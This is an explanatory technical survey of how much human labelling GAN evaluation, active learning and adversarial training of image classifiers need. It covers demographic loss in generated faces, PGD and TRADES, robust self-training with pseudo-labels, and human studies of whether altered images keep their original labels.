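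A more direct check is to train a classifier on the generated pictures and test it on real ones, as Ravuri and Vinyals did. Nobody needs to look at the generated pictures, but the real ones need labels, which usually come from people. Overall accuracy can also hide a failure on a small group unless somebody has recorded which test pictures belong to that group.

### Groups that shrink in the generated data

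*Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) used human labels to measure how often different groups appeared in generated pictures. The researchers collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities, most of whom looked white and male, and trained several GANs on them. Crowd workers judged whether each face had mostly masculine or feminine features, or whether the skin looked white. They saw 50 of the original photographs and 50 faces from each of three training runs of two GANs, and the majority vote decided each answer.

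Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the originals but only 6.7% of the faces from DCGAN, a popular GAN that needs little computing power. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.3%. ProGAN, a later design with more varied output, showed no clear loss of feminine faces, but its share of non-white faces still fell to 11.3%. With only 50 originals, the exact size of these drops is uncertain, but the three large ones are very unlikely to be due to chance.

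Jain and colleagues attribute the loss to the discriminator's feedback, which does little to push the generator towards kinds of face that the discriminator rarely receives. They also take the workers' votes as a sign that DCGAN drew feminine and non-white faces less clearly. When they required more votes to count a face as feminine or non-white, the share that qualified fell for DCGAN's faces but stayed about the same for the original photographs. Labellers can disagree for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the counts.

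A program can do some of this counting. Jain and colleagues also ran 5,000 photographs and 5,000 faces from each of three GANs through a commercial gender classifier from Microsoft. It labelled 16.5% of the photographs female, compared with 11.8% of the faces from DCGAN and 3.9% of those from AdaGAN, a GAN designed to avoid losing variety. These results showed the same problem the crowd workers had found, on far more pictures, although the measured loss for DCGAN was smaller. But someone first had to suspect that women were disappearing and choose a classifier that could check, and a gender classifier would not have detected the loss of non-white faces.

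GANs that alter existing pictures can misrepresent a group even when they keep everyone in it. Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN, a GAN of this kind, to make celebrities in photographs look like engineering professors. It added glasses and smiles, but in the examples they show, it also lightened the skin of non-white people and gave women more masculine features. They didn't measure how often this happened. If a developer copied labels such as "woman" from the original photographs to the altered ones, some might no longer fit.

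### People label what the classifier is least sure of

Active learning involves people more regularly in training. A program chooses the examples whose labels should help the classifier most, and people label only those. In ordinary active learning, the program chooses from a pool of unlabelled real examples. Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, used a GAN to generate the examples instead.

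Their classifier was a support vector machine, which turns a picture x into features φ(x) and computes a score, W·φ(x) + b, where W and b are its parameters. A positive score means one class, such as "7", and a negative score means the other, such as "5". The classifier is least sure when the score is close to zero. Zhu and Bento therefore searched for random numbers z that bring the score of the generated picture G(z) as close to zero as possible:

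minimize over z: |W·φ(G(z)) + b|

The full procedure works as follows.

1. Train the GAN on all the unlabelled pictures. Its generator does not change after this.
2. Have people label 50 real pictures, chosen at random, and train the classifier on them.
3. Start from random values of z and follow the gradient until the classifier's score for G(z) is near zero. Restart from other values to get more pictures.
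4. Have people label a batch of ten of these pictures.
5. Add them to the training set, retrain the classifier, and return to the third step until the labelling budget runs out.

Zhu and Bento point out the similarity to adversarial training. But a picture generated from random numbers has no existing label to copy, so a person must label each one.

The method did well when the test digits came from a different source than the training digits. Zhu and Bento trained on 5s and 7s from MNIST and tested on USPS, another handwritten-digit dataset. A classifier trained on all 11,000 labelled MNIST images was right 70.4% of the time. With 250 labels, their method reached 76.4% and ordinary training reached 67.9%. With 350 labels, their method also beat ordinary active learning. These accuracies are low for such an easy task because Zhu and Bento chose a simple classifier for comparing ways to select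 examples.

When the test digits also came from MNIST, the method did worse than ordinary active learning, and its accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that the generator kept making nearly identical pictures near the boundary between the classes. A pool contains a limited number of such pictures, so ordinary selection soon has to move on to different ones. In the USPS test, adding one round of random selection after every five rounds of generated pictures worked better than either approach alone.

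Zhu and Bento first tried cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, but their labellers couldn't confidently identify most of the generated animals, so the researchers switched to cars and horses. Even then, some pictures showed neither, and the labellers were told to skip them. The labellers were therefore also checking whether examples were valid, work that a count of labels doesn't include. Better generators would help, but perhaps not completely, because the search looks for pictures on the boundary between two classes, and a picture halfway between a cat and a dog may have no correct label.

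Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, avoid the problem by showing people only real pictures. Their program uses each generated picture as a search query, finds similar real pictures in the pool, and sends those for labelling. This gives people clear pictures to label, but the classifier can't train on examples that the pool doesn't contain. *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning* (2019) keeps the synthetic examples. The program first selects an informative real example for labelling, and the generator then makes a new example based on it. The generator and the classifier also train together, whereas Zhu and Bento's generator stayed the same while the classifier improved.

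### Medical data need experts

Judging a medical image takes a specialist, whereas almost anyone can recognise a horse. Stein and colleagues leave open whether their findings about scores apply to medical images, so developers can't assume that a score validated on photographs can replace a specialist's judgement.

Correcting a proposed label takes an expert less time than producing a complete one when most of the proposal is right. In medical segmentation, a GAN can propose the outline of an organ or tumour, and an expert then moves the parts that are wrong before the outline is used as a training label. But GAN training rewards outlines that resemble an expert's, so a wrong outline may still look plausible enough for a hurried reviewer to accept.

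*Addressing the data bottleneck in medical deep learning models* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of pancreatic cancer in which the researchers had too few real cases. A GAN made synthetic cases, and experts labelled these along with cases that the model had flagged as suspect. The researchers also used the experts' feedback on the synthetic cases to improve the next batch. A comment on why a case is unrealistic might prevent the same fault in many later cases, whereas a label applies to only one. The researchers cannot learn from either which kinds of patient the generator has left out, because the experts respond only to the cases they see.

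For some medical measurements, a simulation can supply the label. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a model by Chen and colleagues that predicted the level of calcification from CT scans in aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Their GAN generated images in the regions where the model was uncertain, and a physics-based simulation labelled them. This made labelling up to ten times as efficient as it was with randomly generated images. No expert had to interpret a blurred synthetic scan, but the method needs a simulation that can calculate the right answer and that someone has checked against real patients.

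## How does training on adversarial examples work, and how many human labels does it need?

In adversarial training, a program alters the training inputs before each update to raise the model's loss as much as it can within a set limit. The altered inputs keep their original labels, so people don't have to label them, but a robust model needs many more original examples than an ordinary one. In experiments on small images, most of the extra examples were almost as useful without human labels as with them.

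### The worst-case objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its label and L for the loss. The perturbation δ comes from S, the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and E is an average over examples. The inner maximum describes an attack on the current model, and the outer part describes training against that attack.

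For pictures, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by no more than a limit ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

If a model has low loss on the worst perturbation in S, it has low loss on all the others too, so it resists every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. But for a neural network, the program can only search for a bad perturbation, which may not be the worst. The formula also uses the original label y for every δ, so S must be small enough for that label to stay correct.

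### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, using the original's label.
3. Move every coordinate by a small fixed step, α, in whichever direction raises the loss.
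4. If a coordinate is now further than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered input, again using the original's label.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input, "sign" keeps only the direction of change for each coordinate, and Π is the projection. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The cheap method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of length ε from the original input and stops.

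For example, suppose a model takes two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 2a − b. A positive score means "spam" and a negative one means "not spam". A person has labelled the input (0.3, 0.4) as spam, and the model also classifies it as spam, since its score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack lowers a and raises b. For simplicity, it starts from the original input and changes each coordinate by 0.06 per step. The first step gives (0.24, 0.46) and a score of 0.02. The second would give (0.18, 0.52), but both coordinates would then be more than 0.1 from their original values, so the projection moves them back to (0.2, 0.5). The score there is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model's answer changes to "not spam". Further steps lead back to the same point, which has the highest loss within the limit.

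The program now trains on (0.2, 0.5) with the label "spam". With the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, one update changes the model's weights from 2 and −1 to about 2.10 and −0.74. The altered input then scores about 0.05, so the model classifies it as spam again. Nobody checked whether (0.2, 0.5) is spam, and the update would have been the same if it were not.

The attack lowered the score by 0.3, which is the limit times the total size of the weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score.

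Many different perturbations can each be worse than any similar one, so PGD might stop at one that is milder than the worst overall. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a model which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, since there could be a much worse perturbation that following gradients doesn't find.

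Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

### When the label leaks into the attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that using the true label to make the attack can invalidate a test of robustness. They trained an ImageNet classifier on examples from the one-step attack and then tested it with the same attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8. The classifier was right on 76.6% of unaltered pictures and 88.7% of attacked ones, so the attack was no longer making the pictures harder to classify.

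They called this effect label leaking. The one-step method uses the true label to calculate how to change the picture, and the change is so simple and regular that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it.

The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. One such attack pushes each picture towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a classifier with this attack, and it was right on 77.3% of unaltered pictures and, as expected, a smaller share of attacked ones (73.4%). The effect also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the perturbations were more varied.

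A program can make adversarial examples without any human labels, but the results depend on which class the attack uses in place of the label. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a model against an attack that pushed each picture away from the model's own predicted class, accuracy under the one-step attack was 40.9%, barely above the 37.9% for a model with no adversarial training. Pushing towards a random class or the least likely one gave about 76%. All of these versions still used the human label to update the model.

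Avoiding the leak also did not make the models robust in general. A classifier trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class fell to 3.0% accuracy against a many-step version of the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks and got no benefit. Mądry and colleagues later made such training work on much smaller pictures, but found that the network had to be large. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks assigned every picture to the same class.

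### Asking for the same answer instead of the right one

The TRADES method, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues' *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates the part of robust training that needs a label from the part that doesn't. It builds on the fact that a model can fail on an attacked input in two ways. Either the model was already wrong about the original input, or it was right but a permitted perturbation is enough to change its answer. The share of inputs on which the model fails under attack is the sum of the shares that fail in each way.

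TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

minimize over f: E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the original and f(x′) is its prediction for an altered copy within the limit. The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss. The right-hand term is large when some permitted change to the input causes a large change in the prediction, and 1/λ sets the weight of this term. The program finds x′ with PGD, but measures the loss against the model's own prediction for the original. It must first add a little random noise to the original, because the two predictions are identical there and the gradient is zero.

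In the worked example, the logistic function converts the original score of 0.2 into a 55% probability of spam and the attacked score of −0.1 into 47.5%. The right-hand term penalises the difference between these probabilities, whether or not the message is spam.

Only the left-hand term contains the label y, so developers can estimate the right-hand term from unlabelled examples, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues point out. Training still needs the left-hand term, because a model that classifies everything as "spam" never changes its output and so scores perfectly on the right-hand term.

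Reducing one of the two terms can also increase the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an artificial example in which the classes alternate in stripes as narrow as the perturbation limit. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attack. The trade-off was milder on CIFAR-10. With a small network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. People have to decide for each use how many ordinary mistakes are worth accepting for protection against attacks.

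TRADES with a larger network reached 56.6% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack. Stronger attacks later reduced both figures.

### Why robust models need more examples

Mądry and colleagues' model had a robust accuracy of nearly 100% on its training pictures but about 46% on test pictures, so much of its learned resistance to attacks did not carry over to new pictures.

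Schmidt and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in 2018, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates and builds on it. The explanation assumes two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in which every input is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class are scattered around a point μ and inputs from the other around −μ, with so much random noise that no single number is enough to identify the class. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to estimate μ. It then uses the coordinates of this estimate as weights.

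With few training examples, the weights are roughly right overall but individually noisy. On an ordinary input, the errors from thousands of noisy weights mostly cancel out. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε will use each coordinate's weight to choose the harmful direction, even when that weight is mostly noise, so the errors add up. The learner has to average many more examples to remove the noise.

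If n₀ examples are enough for a useful ordinary classifier, a useful robust one needs roughly

n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. When inputs have very many coordinates, this is far more than n₀, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid it.

Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples need no human labels. In their method, a first classifier trained on n₀ labelled examples assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones, and averaging these pseudo-labelled examples gives the final classifier. With a constant multiple of the number above, this classifier fails on at most one attacked input in a thousand. The proof requires only about 58% of the pseudo-labels to be right. The correct ones then outnumber the wrong ones, so the average still points towards μ, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows.

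Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that a single labelled example suffices in a version of the problem with less noise. Each class in this problem is one round cloud of points, so one label is enough to match the clouds to the classes. Real photographs probably don't form such tidy clouds, so the number of labels they need has to be found by experiment.

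### Replacing labels with unlabelled pictures

Both groups ran such experiments. Uesato and colleagues combined two ways of using an unlabelled picture. The first trains the model to give the same prediction before and after the perturbation, as TRADES does. The second uses an ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled pictures, to assign a pseudo-label, which adversarial training then uses like a human label.

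Carmon and colleagues used pseudo-labels in a procedure they call robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled pictures in the ordinary way, with no attacks. It only has to label unaltered pictures, so it doesn't need to be robust.
2. Have it assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled picture.
3. Train a new model on both sets with the TRADES objective.

Both groups measured the effect of missing labels by hiding the labels on pictures that people had already labelled. They compared three models: one trained on the small labelled set alone, one also given the extra pictures without labels, and one also given them with labels. The table shows each model's robust accuracy, and the last column shows the share of the improvement that remained when the extra pictures' labels were hidden.

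| Experiment | Labelled pictures | Extra pictures | No extra | Extra, unlabelled | Extra, labelled | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| House numbers, Uesato and colleagues | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| House numbers, Carmon and colleagues | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |

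Uesato and colleagues describe their result as over 95% of the improvement from labelled data, and in one place as 97.6% for CIFAR-10. Those percentages seem to be ratios of final accuracies, since 54.1 is about 97.5% of 55.5. The share of the gain is slightly lower, but it still supports the conclusion that the extra pictures matter much more than their labels.

Uesato and colleagues used a tenth or less of the labels and lost between one and two percentage points of robust accuracy.

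### Where the unlabelled pictures come from

Hiding the labels of a labelled dataset makes for an easier test than using pictures that were never labelled, as it did for the semi-supervised GANs, because people had already sorted the pictures. Uesato and colleagues point out that for CIFAR-10, people had also rejected line drawings and pictures showing more than one instance of the object.

For a harder test, both groups used 80 Million Tiny Images, which a program had collected from web searches for some 75,000 words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the other pictures show nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers filtered them automatically. Uesato and colleagues kept pictures whose search word matched a class, removed near-copies of test pictures, and ranked the remainder by a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence. Training with 4,000 labels and 32,000 of these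 pictures gave a robust accuracy of 48.6%, about 16 points higher than with the labelled pictures alone but 5.5 points lower than with pictures that people had selected.

Carmon and colleagues used a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" to select 500,000 pictures, which they added with pseudo-labels to all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Their model was 62.5% accurate against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra pictures. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%, so more data eased the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy. Without attacks during training, a model trained on the same pictures and pseudo-labels was right on 96.4% of unaltered pictures but none of the attacked ones.

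They also tried to get more use out of the labelled pictures by cropping, covering or recolouring them. This improves ordinary accuracy but had almost no effect on robust accuracy, so the model seems to need new pictures, not just altered versions of old ones.

When Carmon and colleagues also hid most of CIFAR-10's labels, a model trained with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 web pictures beat one trained on all 50,000 labels without the web pictures. The 8,000 figure slightly understates how many labels the method needs, because the classifier that selected the web pictures had also learned the ten classes from human labels, as had the one that Uesato and colleagues used for ranking. A developer with only a few thousand labels would have to build the filter from those, and it would let through more irrelevant pictures.

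Irrelevant pictures do some harm. In Carmon and colleagues' theory, if only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. In practice, their models still improved when half of the web pictures were random. Uesato and colleagues found that going from 100,000 to 200,000 web pictures helped, but with 500,000 their model's accuracy under their strongest attack was 49.0%, compared with 52.6% for TRADES without any web pictures. They attribute this to the lower-ranked pictures, which often belonged to none of the classes.

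Their best result under that attack was 56.3%, but most of the improvement over TRADES appeared only when they also used a much deeper network. With a network of the same depth, 200,000 web pictures added less than one point. In their experiments, the benefit of unlabelled data was therefore much clearer when labels were scarce than when they had 50,000. Carmon and colleagues gained seven points with all the labels, which suggests that how the pictures are selected and used also matters.

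The extra pictures could come from a generative model instead of a web search. Each picture's label would be either the class the model was asked to generate or the class the first classifier assigned, and both kinds of label ultimately depend on human labels. Diffusion models look like a better source than GANs, because robust training needs new and varied pictures, and ImageNet classifiers trained only on generated pictures did much better when the pictures came from diffusion models. However, those tests measured ordinary accuracy, and pictures that are good enough for ordinary training might still work poorly for training a model to resist attacks.

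### How good do pseudo-labels have to be?

There is some disagreement about how much errors in pseudo-labels matter. Uesato and colleagues tested this by introducing errors into the pseudo-labels of 16,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. When they replaced labels at random, robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half were wrong. They also produced more realistic errors by training the classifier that assigned the labels on fewer pictures. Robust accuracy stayed roughly flat as the classifier's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even when that error rate reached 48%, the final model's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of a model trained without unlabelled pictures.

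Ordinary training was much more sensitive to realistic errors. Ordinary accuracy fell by nearly 0.8 points for each additional point of error in the pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to what the unlabelled pictures teach the model. A picture of a cat with the pseudo-label "dog" teaches it the wrong name, but still teaches it to keep the same answer when a few pixels change, which is what robust models lack.

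Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, conclude instead that the quality of pseudo-labels limits the method. They trained small networks on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and up to 46,000 pseudo-labelled ones, and varied the share of correct pseudo-labels. Both ordinary and robust accuracy rose clearly as the pseudo-labels improved. When the pseudo-labels were bad, adding more pseudo-labelled images made the damage worse.

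In their experiments, a classifier trained only on the 4,000 labelled pictures got about 73% of the pseudo-labels right. It never learned from the unlabelled pictures, so adding more did not improve its labels. Zhang, Han and colleagues replaced it with two networks that train together on both sets. Training rewards the networks for agreeing about unlabelled pictures, so that each can correct some of the other's mistakes. With that reward alone, they would gradually become identical and repeat the same mistakes, so each also trains on adversarial examples made against the other, which keeps them different. This raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90%, depending on the number of unlabelled pictures, and the final models were more robust.

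The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions. An error rate of 27% is already beyond the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also relied more on the pseudo-labels. In some of their experiments, every term in the loss used them. In the others, the TRADES term that needs no label had a sixth of the weight that the inventors of TRADES used for their best result. Most likely, moderately wrong pseudo-labels do little harm when most of the training signal comes from keeping predictions stable, and considerably more harm otherwise.

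The first few thousand labels a team buys are worth the most, because they determine whether the pseudo-labels are 70% or 90% right. Better use of the unlabelled pictures can partly replace buying more labels, as it did for the paired networks, which used no additional human labels.

### The labels that remain

Every method here starts from a seed set, a small collection of pictures that people have labelled. Without it, a model could learn to give stable answers but not which answers are right, and there would be no first classifier to assign pseudo-labels. Common mistakes in the seed set will also spread. If people label huskies as wolves in the seed set, the first classifier will probably mislabel thousands of unlabelled huskies the same way, and adversarial training will make the final model keep giving that answer under attack.

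People also have to label the test set, because pseudo-labels would count any mistakes the robust model inherited from the first classifier as correct. If both models called every husky a wolf, for example, those answers would be scored as right.

Checking a model can take more labels than training it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues set aside another 10,000 labelled pictures from the training set for validation, or comparing versions of a model during development. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 more. Developers can reuse these labels for many models, so the labelling work per model is small. But for a new task, such as recognising a rare disease in scans, somebody would have to label the validation and test pictures before anyone could know whether 4,000 training labels were enough.

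## Does an adversarial example keep its original label?

The original label is usually still correct for an adversarial example made by slightly changing a picture. It is less likely to be correct when larger changes are allowed or the model under attack is already robust, and it is often wrong when a program rewrites text. Adversarial training copies the original label in all these cases, so it can train a model on wrong labels.

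### Two kinds of error near a correct answer

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a small change can lead to a wrong answer. The model's answer to an input x is f(x), and the labelling oracle's is O(x). The original input x is one that the model classifies correctly, and x* is an altered copy within the limit ε.

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The model changes its answer, and the definition assumes that the oracle would not.
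- In an invariance-based adversarial example, f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x). The model keeps its answer although the right one has changed. The new label must be a real class, not the garbage class.

In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a robust model still answers "3".

Robust accuracy measures only the first kind of error. A test program scores every altered picture against its original label, so it marks "3" as correct for the picture that now shows a 5. Training against the worst case within a limit has the same flaw because it also uses the original labels.

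### Why a better measure of distance is hard to find

No single limit, however small, works well if the measure of distance disagrees with human judgement. Suppose the closest picture that people would label differently is at distance 5 from the original, while some pictures that they would label the same are at distance 8. A model trained with a limit below 5 may still fail on the pictures at distance 8, but a limit above 5 would train it to give the original label to a picture of something else.

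The usual measures of how much an image has changed do not always match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then separately added invisible random noise to the original photograph. Both changes were the same size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A model whose label stays the same under all changes of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a model whose label can change may misclassify the noisy photograph. Any collection of photographs with small objects will have this problem, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

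A distance measure that always matched human judgement would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues define it as one that places every input closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove that building it is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure and one labelled picture of each of the ten digits, we could classify every new picture of a digit correctly by giving it the label of the closest of the ten, because by definition the closest one has the same label.

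This rules out a perfect measure for any unsolved task, but not one that is good enough for small changes. Measuring how often copied labels fail in practice requires people.

### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST, which they chose because it was the only image task on which models resisted fairly large changes. For each digit, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and built a perturbation from the difference between the two. It made 100 altered digits for each limit on the perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit, trying to turn each into another digit.

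Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and there was almost no disagreement about the unaltered ones. When each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.3, people gave a new label, by the 70% rule, to 21% of the automated examples and 26% of the hand-made ones. At a limit of 0.4, the shares were 37% and 88%. In another version, the program could change pixels by any amount but had to change as few as possible. People gave a new label to 55 of those 100 digits, and the successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

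Robust models did badly on the digits whose label had changed. At the 0.3 limit, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with that limit never did. These figures come from a few dozen images at most, but in a series of networks trained with increasing limits, those with larger limits also agreed with people less often. A training limit of 0.2 was enough to make a network do worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

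They also tested a certified model, which has a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter certain answers. The proof covered 87% of test digits at a limit of 0.4. On the automated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples it matched people's labels on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even when the correct answer changes.

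A model can ignore such large changes and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the tidiness of MNIST, where every digit is centred and straightened, so crude clues work better than they should. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is hard to disguise with small changes, but it is a poor guide to whether people would read a digit as an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training weakened such clues, and the resulting models agreed with people more often. With large limits on the size of the changes, they still agreed with people less often than a model with no defence.

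The 88% figure shows what a person can do when trying to change a digit's meaning. An attack such as PGD is designed only to raise the model's loss, and much of what it adds looks like noise. Perturbation limits are also far tighter for photographs, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03 on the scale used for digits. So the digit study proves that copied labels can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail in ordinary adversarial training.

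### Invalid pictures in a standard test

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came closer to measuring whether adversarial examples keep their original labels. They investigated why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained near 71% when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%.

They trained over 200 combinations of network and data set and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict the loss under attack. For training pictures of perfect quality, one of the formulas reduces to

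L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. Most of the pictures came from generative models, and the full formula also includes their FID, since worse pictures raise both B and E.

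The fitted curve, converted into accuracy, levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That estimate extends the curve far beyond the evidence, since all of Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments together used a little over 10²² operations. The plateau is therefore uncertain, and they looked for independent evidence of it.

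They used the scaling laws to choose the size of a new network and trained it on seven generated pictures for every real one. It reached 73.71% accuracy on AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered pictures. Another network trained only on generated pictures and still reached 71.7%, so generated pictures can be good enough for robust training. However, the generators imitate CIFAR-10, so they still rely on a collection that people sorted.

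The best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of Bartoldson's research team and GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, labelled each of these and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the pictures, or 28% of the network's apparent errors, were invalid.

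In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Those pictures seemed to show a clear example of the wrong class, such as a horse that had become a deer. In the others, people could not make out a clear object.

The average person was right on about 64% of the 2,629 pictures. If people got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the scaling laws. Without the invalid pictures, the same calculation gives 96.46% for people and 79.49% for the network. Invalid pictures therefore explain some of the network's shortfall, but at least one person could still recognise most of the pictures it got wrong.

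Three labellers from one research team are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about. Their rule for validity was also generous, since one confident labeller could outvote the other two. On the other hand, CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. People's accuracy was about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, but they still got roughly one in ten wrong, so some of the 727 may have been unclear from the start.

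A larger gap is that nobody checked 7,371 of the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would classify all of them correctly, so 90.46% is an upper estimate. Some of these pictures may also have changed class while the network's answer stayed the same. That would make them invariance-based adversarial examples, which are counted as successes in the test.

The researchers published part of the set as an online quiz and offered the rest to others so that more people could contribute. A stronger replication would use labellers from outside the team, mix altered pictures with unaltered ones, and include a sample of the pictures that the network classified correctly. Until somebody has done that for a given test, "about 7% invalid" is a reasonable working figure for the attacks on this network, but not a general rate.

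Bartoldson and colleagues also found preliminary signs that attacks during training create invalid images. If so, some labels are wrong in the training set as well as the test set.

### Why robust models make the problem worse

An undefended network changes its answer in response to noise that people can't see, so an attack doesn't need to alter what a picture shows. Once training has removed that weakness, the changes that still fool the network are more likely to be ones that people notice too. An experiment in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (Matyasko and Chau, 2018) shows how strong this effect can be.

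Their defence does not assume that an altered picture keeps its label. They wanted a classifier that an attacker could fool only by really changing the digit, and they trained it in a version of GAN training with three parts:

1. An attack takes the place of the generator. It alters a real digit, say a 7, until the classifier confidently answers "1".
2. A second network, the critic, takes the place of the discriminator. It learns to tell these altered digits from real 1s.
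3. The classifier learns to label ordinary digits correctly. It also learns to respond to attacks in such a way that the altered digits fool the critic, which means that they have to look like real 1s.

To test the result, Matyasko and Chau attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits, using two network designs and several kinds of training, and asked crowd workers to label the altered digits. The table gives the share of altered digits that people labelled as the attack's target class. The original label was no longer right for these digits.

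| Training | Simple network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 35.1% | 26.8% |
| Margin maximization | 60.5% | 81.8% |
| Adversary critic | 88.0% | 92.3% |

Virtual adversarial training trains the model to make the same prediction before and after a change to the input, much as TRADES does. Margin maximization trains the model to keep the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples.

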